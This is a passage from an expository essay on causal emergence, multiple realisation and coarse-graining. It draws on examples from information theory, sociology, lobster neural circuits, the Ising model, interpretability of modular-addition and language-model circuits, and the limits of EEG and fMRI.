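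The future values of the five resemblances can be predicted from their current values. The weight between two neurons is a sum over the stored patterns, and each pattern adds to it if the two neurons have the same value in that pattern and subtracts from it if they differ. The total input to any neuron therefore depends on the current activity only through the five resemblances. This means memory retrieval in this model can be described by rules about the resemblances, even though no single neuron stores a memory.

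Most trained networks don't get their weights from such a formula. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that testing a large system for closure is hard, because its ε-machine may be enormous and researchers would have to estimate it from limited data.

In *Emergence* (2025), a review ranging from physics to sociology, McKenzie counts a level as well defined if it has closure. By that standard, the number of molecules in a chamber defines a level. Whether "give medication" does depends on what nurses do when the scanner breaks.

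### Effective information

A closed grouping isn't necessarily worth using. If one component of a system is pure noise, a description that tracks only that component is closed but useless. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, proposes choosing the level with the strongest causal relations and argues that this can be a coarse one, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, use the term differently, for cases where a property of the whole carries more information about its own future than the separate contributions of the parts add up to.

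Hoel's measure is *effective information*. An experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information is the number of bits that knowing the chosen state provides about the next one. It equals the uncertainty about the next state before learning which state was chosen, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterward.

In a simple four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, while state 4 always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses all four equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that state 4 was chosen removes all of this uncertainty, while knowing that one of the others was chosen leaves three equally likely outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. One of those three is chosen three-quarters of the time, so the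 average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits and the effective information is 0.81 bits.

States 1, 2 and 3 can be grouped into one higher-level state. The experimenter now sets the system to the group half the time and to state 4 half the time, and the system always stays where it was put. The effective information is 1 bit, more than for the full description.

The gap grows with the size of the group. If seven states move among themselves and an eighth stays put, the fine description scores about 0.54 bits, and its score approaches zero as the group gets larger. The coarse description still scores 1 bit. Hoel compares this to error-correcting codes, which make a noisy channel reliable by using only signals that the receiver won't mix up.

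### Does the gain depend on the choice of interventions?

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, argues that the gain is an artefact of the way Hoel compares the levels. Choosing two groups equally often isn't the same as choosing four states equally often. When the experimenter chooses the group half the time, states 1, 2 and 3 each get a probability of 1/6, while state 4 gets 1/2. In the example above, using the same probabilities at both levels removes the gain:

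| Probability of choosing states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the fine score in the top row with the coarse score in the bottom row. Aaronson points out that the coarse score can never be higher than the fine score in the same row, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

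Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that sharing the probabilities puts fine-level information into coarse-level experiments. To test a light switch, an experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic arrangements that make up each position. People don't test switches this way, so Hoel has a point about ordinary experiments. But this only justifies a choice of probabilities at the coarse level. It doesn't show that the fine description lacks anything, since an experimenter who used the probabilities in the bottom row would get the whole bit from the fine description.

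Comolatti and Hoel tried a different defence in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). They compared many measures of causal strength and several ways of choosing interventions, and found gains at the coarse level in almost every case. The one exception was overall effective information calculated with the states' naturally occurring probabilities. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one formula, though the exception is close to the case Aaronson had in mind.

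Eberhardt and Lee also object in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that maximising effective information can merge states that have different effects. They compare such groups to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds. If the two kinds affect the heart differently, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies how much of each to add. In one of their three-state systems, maximising effective information groups two states that move to the third with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The grouping scores 0.6788 bits against 0.6787, even though it isn't lumpable.

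Their other main example is another three-state system, in which states 1 and 2 each move to state 3 with probability 0.5, so grouping them is lumpable. Effective information favours the grouping if the experimenter looks one step ahead, but not two. The grouping is still lumpable over two steps, so the change comes from the measure, not from how well the group predicts its own future.

### Hoel's revised theory

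Hoel (2025) responds to several of these criticisms in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The new score divides effective information by its largest possible value, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. It is highest when each state reliably leads to one next state and different states lead to different ones. Hoel also now discards groupings that misrepresent the fine-level dynamics, which should rule out many of the mergers that Eberhardt and Lee object to.

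The earlier theory identified a single best level. The revised theory merges states step by step along a path from fine to coarse, and defines each level's contribution as its gain in score over the previous level. In the four-state example, the full description scores 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. The final level contributes the most on this path (0.42), but the intermediate level also contributes (0.17).

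Hoel still recommends choosing the states equally often at each level, but the coarse description's gain no longer depends on doing so. With the shared probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, both descriptions carry 1 bit. The fine description could carry up to 2 bits and the coarse one only 1, so the fine one scores 0.5 and the coarse one scores 1.

This answers the charge that the gain vanishes under shared probabilities. However, the remaining gain comes from the division, because both descriptions carry the same information about the future and the coarse one uses fewer states. Hoel treats this gain as causal strength, but someone who shares Aaronson's view could accept every number and call it economy of description.

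Hoel also argues that closure and lumpability only identify valid descriptions and don't measure what those descriptions add. That seems right, and it suggests using closure to test whether a group follows its own rules, then a score like Hoel's to choose among the groups that pass.

Candidate groupings are hard to find because the number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of states. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and eight in 4,140. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the revised theory from a single path to all possible groupings. One of their examples has five states: one that the system starts from, two that form a cycle and two that it never leaves. Of the 52 possible groupings, only five improve on every finer description beneath them. The largest gain comes from sorting the states into start, cycle and end, which is how a person would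 probably describe the system. Larger systems have too many groupings to check, so Jansma and Hoel sample them.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, argue that any claim of emergence depends on how the parts are grouped and which property the grouping is supposed to improve. They reduce two 450-node networks to nine communities each. By all three of their measures, one coarse network is better connected than its original and the other is worse connected. Several groupings may tie for best on a given property, and even the best may not improve on the fine-grained description.

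### Relations that reverse between levels

A pattern among groups can also be the opposite of the pattern among their members. The classic example is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), in which the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to study immigration and illiteracy. He measured their *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

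About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the United States, and the correlation across individuals between being an immigrant and being illiterate was 0.12. Yet regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Across the nine regions into which the census divides the country, the correlation between the share of immigrants and the share of illiterate people was −0.62, and across states it was −0.53. Someone who saw only these regional and state figures might wrongly guess that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

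The reversal arose because immigrants tended to settle in places where the native-born were relatively literate. Two invented states with equal populations show how this works:

| | Immigrants' share of the population | Illiteracy among immigrants | Illiteracy among the native-born | Illiteracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 10% | 12% | 8% | 8.4% |
| State Y | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3.7% |

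Immigrants are less literate than the native-born in both states, but the state with more immigrants has less illiteracy.

The *ecological fallacy* is inferring facts about individuals from correlations between groups. Such an inference can overstate the strength of a relation even when it gets the direction right. Robinson found that, after generations of slavery and segregated schooling, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the nine larger regions.

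The correlations between regions describe regions accurately, so someone who knows only a region's share of immigrants can use them to guess its illiteracy rate. But they don't show what would happen if that share changed. If immigrants' share of State X's population rose from 10% to 30% and illiteracy within each group stayed the same, overall illiteracy would rise from 8.4% to 9.2%, although the comparison with State Y suggests it would fall.

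## Why one high-level pattern can have many low-level causes

The same web page can arrive in seven segments or nineteen, and many different sets of molecular velocities give a gas the same temperature. These cases of multiple realisation cause little argument, because people agree on what a web page or a temperature is. Multiple realisation is more contentious for states like pain, whose physical basis may vary from one species to the next.

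### Pain, money and jade

In the 1960s many philosophers thought that each kind of mental state was a kind of brain state, so that pain would simply be a certain type of nerve-cell activity. Hilary Putnam argued against this in *Psychological Predicates* (1967):

- If pain is one kind of brain state, every creature in pain must be in that state.
- Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can probably all feel pain.
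- Their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to share a physical state that occurs when, and only when, they are in pain.
- So pain is probably not a kind of brain state.

The theory covers every mental state, so it would be false if two species shared even one, such as hunger, without sharing its physical basis. Putnam suggested defining a mental state by its role instead, meaning what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it affects other mental states.

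Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). According to Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good. People have used shells, coins, banknotes and cheques as money, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. Translating the law into physics would require replacing "money" with a long list like "shells or coins or banknotes or ...". Fodor argued that physical laws aren't about such lists. Gresham's law would then have no counterpart in physics, even though every payment is a physical event.

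Jaegwon Kim turned this around in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). If the physical bases of pain differ so much, why think that pain is a single kind of thing? Kim's comparison was jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who weighs a hundred pieces of jadeite will find that they are about 3.3 times as dense as water, but this is no guide to nephrite, which is about 3.0 times as dense. Kim thought that pain has the same problem. A particular pain has whatever effects its physical basis has, so if the bases are different enough, human pain and octopus pain need separate sciences. (Kim's argument that physical causes leave nothing for mental ones to do is a different one.)

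Fodor replied in 1997 that whether a generalisation carries over from one physical basis to another is an empirical question, and that psychology and economics have found some that do, though he admitted he had no idea why. Ned Block offered a partial explanation the same year: natural selection and human design favour things that produce the same effect. Wings made of feathers, skin or metal, for example, all have to produce lift. This explanation gives reason to expect similarity only in the effects that selection or design favoured. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) instead questioned Putnam's premise. Neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species, so some of the apparent variety may come from describing pain in broad terms but brains in fine detail.

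Kim's objection seems right about some groups and wrong about others. In the Ehrenfest gas, nearly 850 million arrangements put 30 of the 40 molecules on the left, and all of them give the same probabilities for the next count. This property, lumpability, means that evidence about how the count changes in one arrangement applies to the rest. The objection does seem right about the density of jade, because measurements of jadeite don't apply to nephrite.

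### One rhythm, 450,000 circuits

A small cluster of neurons attached to a lobster's stomach produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups fire bursts in a fixed order, repeating about every 1.5 seconds. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely the parts of such a circuit have to be set.

The simulated circuit has a pacemaker cell and two follower cells, called LP and PY. There are five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Seven synapses connect the cells, and each can have one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to practically fix the receiving cell's voltage. That makes 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths, and 20,250,000 circuits in all.

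| Circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measured features of the rhythm also fall within the normal range for 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 452,516 circuits with a normal rhythm include all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses cover the full range from zero to 100. Prinz and colleagues then picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 others that matched it to within 10% on every feature. Most of the synapses in these circuits still varied over the full range.

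The rhythm does provide some information about the circuit. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the normal circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. Fast, medium and slow rhythms came from different versions of the pacemaker, so the speed helps identify which pacemaker a circuit has. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study with a modified version of the model, likewise found that changes to the synapses disrupt the rhythm less than changes to the cells.

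*Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built. A combination that works in a computer may not occur in any lobster. A real circuit also has to keep working when hormones and other chemicals alter its neurons, and Prinz and colleagues accept that this requirement could narrow the range of working combinations. They also cite measurements in which the same neuron's electrical properties differ severalfold between animals, so some of the variation is real. But the figure of 450,000 is a count of the combinations that work in the model and not an estimate of how many have evolved.

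### How detail drops out of an Ising chain

Fodor found it mysterious that systems with different low-level details should behave alike at a high level. In 2000 the philosopher Robert Batterman pointed out that physicists can explain some cases by coarse-graining a system repeatedly and seeing which details disappear.

The one-dimensional Ising chain is a simple model of a magnet. It is a row of *spins*, each pointing up or down. A number K, the *coupling*, sets how strongly neighbouring spins tend to point the same way. Two neighbours are e^(2K) times as likely to point the same way as to point opposite ways, about 7.4 times for K = 1.

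One step of coarse-graining ignores every second spin. To find out how strongly the remaining spins are linked, take three spins in a row and ignore the middle one:

- If the outer spins agree, the middle one can agree with both, which has a relative weight of e^(2K), or with neither, which has a weight of e^(−2K).
- If the outer spins disagree, the middle one always agrees with exactly one of them. Either way the weight is 1, for a total of 2.

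The outer spins are therefore cosh 2K times as likely to agree as to disagree, where cosh 2K = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2. The remaining spins also form an Ising chain, with a new coupling K′ for which e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, so K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

| Steps | Original distance between remaining neighbours | Coupling, starting from 1.0 | Coupling, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
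| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.000004 |

Both couplings approach zero, where spins are independent. Neighbours agree 88% and 73% of the time in the original chains, but 50.6% and 50.0% of the time after four steps. Someone who sees only every sixteenth spin would therefore need a lot of data to tell the chains apart.

In two or more dimensions there is also a *critical* coupling, at which the pattern of spins looks statistically the same at every scale. Very different systems behave alike near their critical points. For example, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks to zero by the same mathematical rule as the magnetisation of certain magnets. This similarity, called *universality*, arises because repeated coarse-graining removes the details in which the systems differ. Nobody has done a similar calculation for pain or money,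 so Batterman's answer to Fodor remains an analogy in those cases.

### Power laws without a critical state

Because of universality, researchers may be tempted to infer a mechanism from a large-scale pattern. Many quantities in a critical system follow a *power law*, which means that doubling the size of an event always divides its frequency by the same factor. Bursts of activity in brain tissue often follow a power law too, and some neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain operates near a critical point.

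But power laws have other causes. Suppose colonies of bacteria start with one cell and keep doubling, but before each doubling, half of the colonies still growing stop for good. Half of all the colonies reach two cells, a quarter reach four and an eighth reach eight, so the share that reaches size *s* is 1/*s*. If three-quarters stop each time, the share is 1/*s*². Any other stopping rate also gives a power law, so the rate doesn't need a special value, unlike the coupling in a critical magnet.

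In *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2017), Touboul and Destexhe found power laws in simulated networks of neurons that were not near a critical point. They still found power laws after replacing the neurons with units that did not interact. On its own, a power law is therefore weak evidence of a critical state.

### The clock and the pizza

Neural networks allow a cleaner test than brains because researchers can train many of them on the same task and inspect every part. A common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

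Very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table, which stores a separate sum for each pair of numbers, with a single rule that applies to all pairs. Their predictions can be identical, but altering one entry in the table affects one sum, while altering the rule affects many. If the numbers wrap around at 5, the table allows 100 independent changes to the predictions and the rule allows 4. These counts don't show which mechanism a trained network has learned, because the count for the same network was 100 or 4 depending on which changes Lžičař permitted.

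Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition with 59 numbers and described two algorithms that they appeared to learn. Both start by representing each number as a point on a circle. With the 12 numbers of an ordinary clock, they work as follows:

- The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their sum of 390° is the same direction as 30°, which is the position of 1. Doing this with coordinates requires multiplication.
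- The *pizza* algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoints for all pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 6 and 7, lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This requires absolute values, which ordinary artificial neurons can compute more easily than products.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

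The algorithm a network seemed to learn depended on its *attention*, the mechanism transformers use to move information between positions. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs from each circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. A network with ordinary attention seemed closer to the clock algorithm.

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modular sum into smaller ones. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 91, and the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the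 second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, so that is the answer.

This can't work exactly with 59 because it is prime. But McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in the trained networks respond most strongly to numbers at roughly regular intervals. Together, neurons with different intervals single out the answer, much as the two lists do. This held for transformers with either kind of attention and for simpler networks.

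*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that activity in the supposed clock network forms the same disc shape as in the pizza network. After studying hundreds of newly trained networks, the paper concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

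The two networks still differ, because in the one that Zhong and colleagues called a pizza, the score of the right answer depends much more on how far apart the inputs are on the circle. So whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how finely we describe them. Bechtel and Mundale made the same point about brains.

### Same algorithm, different parts

The same question arises in language models on a larger scale. Researchers look for *circuits*, subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a given task. The components are often *attention heads*, which each move a particular kind of information between positions in the text.

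Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in a family of models over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete a sentence that mentions John and Mary going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and *name-mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output.

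Individual attention heads changed function during training. In a model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step of the algorithm relied on the expected type of head. The figures were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. The pattern was similar in models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

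The parts also vary between training runs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the answer to a task like the one with John and Mary. One run used a single head and another used five, though both were at least 97% accurate. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found that heads that attend to the previous token consistently appear after about 2 billion tokens of training, but in different places from run to run.

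Such changes don't always happen. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified five heads in a small GPT-2 model that continued repeated sequences, and the same five still did so after further training on a different but similar collection of text.

Some of the apparent stability could also come from describing circuits coarsely. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that sentences like the one about John and Mary fall into several families with distinct circuits, depending, for example, on which name comes first. One name-mover head has the same general role in two of these families but responds to different signals in each.

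*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared coarse and fine circuits across six tasks and five models. When the components were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, typically 89% of the circuit for one example belonged to a common core for the task. But one of the two search methods found cores so similar across tasks that disabling another task's core did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. When the components were single neurons, circuits were specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of each circuit belonged to its task's common core.

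For the same task, the coarse circuits from the two search methods also shared only 23% of the components that either method found. Tigges and colleagues used a single search method throughout, so this difference can't explain the changes they saw, but it makes any list of components less certain. They have stronger evidence that the algorithm persists, though they traced it in only one simple task and one family of models. They expect that harder tasks, which more algorithms can solve, may give different results.

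Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same when components change and moving the explanation to that level. This is sensible as long as researchers also check that the stable description is specific to the task. Li and Subramani's coarse circuits, for example, were not task-specific.

### When single neurons do reveal the algorithm

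Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that single neurons are often good evidence of how a brain or network works, even though many arrangements can produce the same pattern. Their reason is that most of the possible arrangements break some constraint. Two of the constraints they consider most important are that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy.

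Suppose two neurons represent two unrelated quantities, each varying evenly between 0 and 1. With one neuron for each quantity, the average total activity is 1. The neurons could instead represent the sum and the difference, each divided by √2 to keep the scale the same. The difference is sometimes negative, so its neuron needs a constant boost to keep its firing rate from falling below zero, which raises the average total activity to about 1.41. A brain that saves energy should therefore use one neuron per quantity, which makes each neuron easy to interpret.

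The same reasoning applies to the two hand-made networks that detect whether their inputs differ. Summed over the four possible inputs, the neurons' total activity is 5 in network A and 2 in network B. A limit on activity would favour B, in which each neuron detects one way the inputs can differ.

Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of this task in which a third input also reveals the answer, by a margin that varies. When the margin is large, trained networks use two neurons that read the third input. When it is small, they use four neurons, one for each combination of the other two inputs. Looking at the individual neurons is enough to tell which algorithm the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell show that differences in energy use alone can produce this switch.

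The task can also narrow the options. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that networks should arrange numbers along a closed loop if they have learned that order and grouping don't matter in modular addition. This may help explain why the clock and pizza algorithms both start with a circle.

This is consistent with the results on lobsters. Prinz and colleagues' normal circuits have very different synapses but all passed a test of when each cell fires, so recordings of their firing would look much alike. Whittington and Dorrell make a claim about what causes neurons to fire. They think details such as ion channels usually support an algorithm without determining which one the brain uses.

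They also concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers have a fairly good idea of what the brain is computing. In vision, researchers often don't know the algorithm or even the exact task, so it is much harder to work out what arrangements the constraints would rule out.

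## What is lost in signals that add up many units

Whittington and Dorrell's case for studying single neurons only helps researchers who can record them, and many common methods can't. An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of millions of cells, a brain scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, and a training curve averages over everything a neural network is learning. In each case, changes in some units can cancel changes in others or be mistaken for them.

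### The inverse problem

Suppose several sensors each measure a weighted sum of the activity of many sources. If **s** lists the activity of the sources and **v** lists the readings, then **v** = L**s**, where L is a table of weights with one row for each sensor.

Suppose one sensor adds up sources 1 and 2, and another adds up sources 2 and 3. If the three sources have the values (1, −1, 1), both sensors read 0, just as they would if all three sources were silent. Adding any multiple of this pattern to any other activity also leaves the readings unchanged. With 100 such sensors and 10,000 sources, at least 9,900 linearly independent patterns have no effect on the readings.

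Negative values make sense for electric currents, which have a direction. Ruling them out would exclude the pattern (1, −1, 1) but wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both give readings of 1 and 1.

Calculating the readings from the sources is the *forward problem*, which has one answer. The *inverse problem* is to work back from the readings to the sources, and here infinitely many combinations of sources fit the same readings.

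### Why scalp recordings favour neurons that act together

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. When a neuron receives a signal, current flows into the cell in one place and out in another, so the cell briefly has a positive and a negative end. In a compact cell, the two ends are close together and their effects nearly cancel. The cortex has many long *pyramidal cells* lined up side by side, whose voltages can add up. *The functional significance of delta oscillations in cognitive processing* says that this alignment and the cells' synchrony are together the main influence on the strength of the electric field.

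Synchrony affects the size of a summed signal because independent fluctuations mostly cancel. If 10,000 neurons each contribute a fluctuation of size 1 and act independently, their sum typically has a size of about 100. If they all rise and fall together, the sum has a size of 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 between every pair is enough to raise the typical size from 100 to about 3,200.

Brake, Duc and colleagues (2024), in *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend*, simulated realistic neurons and calculated the signal that 16 billion of them would produce at the scalp if they received independent inputs. The signal was about four orders of magnitude weaker than real EEG. Neighbouring neurons would need correlations of only about 0.06 to 0.12 to produce a detectable signal. EEG therefore mostly shows the activity that neurons share, and a region could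 become much more active without a detectable change in the EEG if its neurons didn't act together.

The properties of synapses also affect the signal. The anaesthetic propofol makes inhibitory currents fade more slowly, which changes each neuron's contribution to the EEG over a wide range of frequencies, even if the brain's rhythms stay the same. Brake and colleagues recorded people receiving the drug and found broad changes of the size expected from this effect. After correcting for these changes, they found that only the slow delta rhythm grew stronger within seconds of people losing consciousness. Without the correction, someone could mistake a change in the synapses for a change in rhythm.

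An electrode inside the brain records a *local field potential*. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, this signal is typically about ten times as large as EEG, and researchers generally take it to reflect synaptic activity around the electrode. Herreras (2016), in *Local Field Potentials*, argues that most of it comes from farther away. The difference between the signals at two electrodes 0.1 millimetres apart is 100 to 1,000 times smaller than either signal, so both electrodes must be picking up a source that is either distant or large enough to surround them.

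Herreras also ranks geometry above synchrony. Two equally active populations can produce potentials that differ by several orders of magnitude, and most pathways produce no significant potential. The signal can grow when activity falls. If two sources contribute 5 and −4 at an electrode, the reading is 1, but silencing the second source raises it to 5.

### Guessing where a signal came from

Researchers who want to locate the sources of an EEG have to add assumptions. Suppose both sensors in the three-source example read 1. Three reasonable assumptions give three different answers:

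| Assumption | Estimated activity of sources 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Only one source is active | 0, 1, 0 |
| The total power is as small as possible | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Neighbouring sources are as similar as possible | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

All three fit the readings perfectly. If the true activity is (1, 0, 1), all three are wrong.

*From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis* (Lee and Eom, 2026) describes real methods that involve much the same choices. *Dipole models* assume a few concentrated sources, which suits some epileptic activity but not activity spread over the cortex. *Minimum-norm estimation* selects the solution with the least total power, so it favours sources near the scalp, which need less power to produce a given reading. The *LORETA* family of methods favours smooth patterns but may merge two neighbouring sources into one. *Beamformers* use a separate filter for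 each location to suppress signals from elsewhere. If two distant sources rise and fall together, the filter may treat one as interference and cancel part of the other.

A third sensor that recorded source 1 alone would resolve the ambiguity in the three-source example. Adding sensors outside the head helps less. *The effect of spatial sampling* notes that even a complete measurement of the brain's magnetic field outside the head would not determine the currents inside.

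Researchers can still test whether their assumptions work. *EEG Source Imaging* reports comparisons of several methods with recordings from inside the skull and with patients' outcomes after surgery. Good results are a reason to trust a method on similar patients and activity, but less of a reason to trust it on a pattern of thought that nobody has recorded from inside the skull.

### What a brain scan measures

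*Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) usually measures the *blood-oxygen-level-dependent* (BOLD) signal, which rises when tissue contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin. It doesn't detect electrical activity. Active neurons use up oxygen, which alone would lower the signal. But blood flow normally increases by a larger percentage than oxygen use, so the fresh blood brings more oxygen than the neurons consume and the signal rises.

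A scan divides the brain into small blocks called *voxels*. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives a typical voxel width of 2 to 4 millimetres and a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or 400,000 to 3.2 million neurons per voxel. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* gives about a third of that density, but even then the smallest of these voxels would contain more than 100,000 neurons.

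Even if a voxel's signal exactly followed the total number of spikes, 100 neurons that each fire 50 extra spikes would produce the same signal as 5,000 neurons that each fire one extra spike. The signal doesn't follow spikes that closely. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can’t Do with fMRI*, describes recordings in the visual system of monkeys in which local field potentials predicted the BOLD signal somewhat better than spikes did. In some cases the blood response was undiminished even though the neurons weren't firing at all. Logothetis concludes that the signal reflects a region's inputs and internal processing more than its output, and that it may not differ between excitation and inhibition.

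EEG and fMRI can give different results without either being faulty. *A study of the electro-haemodynamic coupling* points out that the BOLD signal, which fMRI measures, may be equally sensitive to synchronous and asynchronous activity and may not depend on how cells are arranged, whereas EEG depends heavily on both synchrony and cell arrangement.

### When the BOLD signal and oxygen use move in opposite directions

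The same increase in oxygen use can raise or lower the BOLD signal, depending on how much blood flow rises. The oxygen that tissue uses equals the blood flow, times the oxygen content of arriving blood, times the share that the tissue extracts. Suppose a task raises oxygen use by 10%. If flow rises by 20%, the tissue extracts about 8% less oxygen from each unit of blood, so the blood that leaves is richer in oxygen and the signal normally rises. If flow rises by only 5%, the tissue extracts about 5% more oxygen from each unit, and the signal normally falls.

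In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues tested how often this happens. They scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic, an easy control task and rest, and 30 of them also while recalling events from their own lives. Besides the BOLD signal, they measured blood flow and estimated oxygen use from several kinds of scan. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction.

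| Comparison | Share of rising BOLD signals with falling oxygen use | Share of falling BOLD signals with rising oxygen use |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and control task | 31% | 66% |
| Arithmetic and rest | 36% | 52% |
| Memory and control task | 12% | 54% |
| Replication with 10 people | 40% | 40% |

A rise in the signal was therefore a fairly good sign of a rise in oxygen use, but a fall in the signal matched a fall in oxygen use only about half the time. Noise could explain part of this, because a voxel counted as a mismatch even if its oxygen use hardly changed, and random errors alone would push the share of mismatches towards 50%. But when Epp and colleagues ran checks on only the voxels with clear changes in flow or oxygen use, mismatches fell to between 11% and 29% of voxels with rising signals and made up 68% to 78% of those with falling signals.

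In one group of voxels that responded to both arithmetic and memory, the BOLD signal rose by 0.32% during the memory task and fell by 0.29% during arithmetic. Estimated oxygen use rose in both tasks, by 3.5% and 1.7%, but from the BOLD signal alone a researcher would conclude that the tasks had opposite effects.

Oxygen use is only an indirect measure of what neurons are doing, and Epp and colleagues calculated it from scans that have their own errors. But other evidence supports their findings. *Task-evoked deactivations* used radioactive tracers to measure the use of glucose, the brain's main fuel. During one demanding task, glucose use rose in parts of the cortex where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell. However, Logothetis cites work on monkeys in which neurons in the primary visual cortex did fire less when the signal fell. What a fall in the signal means probably depends on the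 region and the task.

### Reverse inference

Even a perfect measure of neural activity wouldn't show what the activity is for. Suppose Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, becomes active while someone listens to music. A researcher who concluded that the listener was using language would be making a *reverse inference*, from activity in a region to a mental process.

Bayes' rule shows how much such an inference is worth:

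P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

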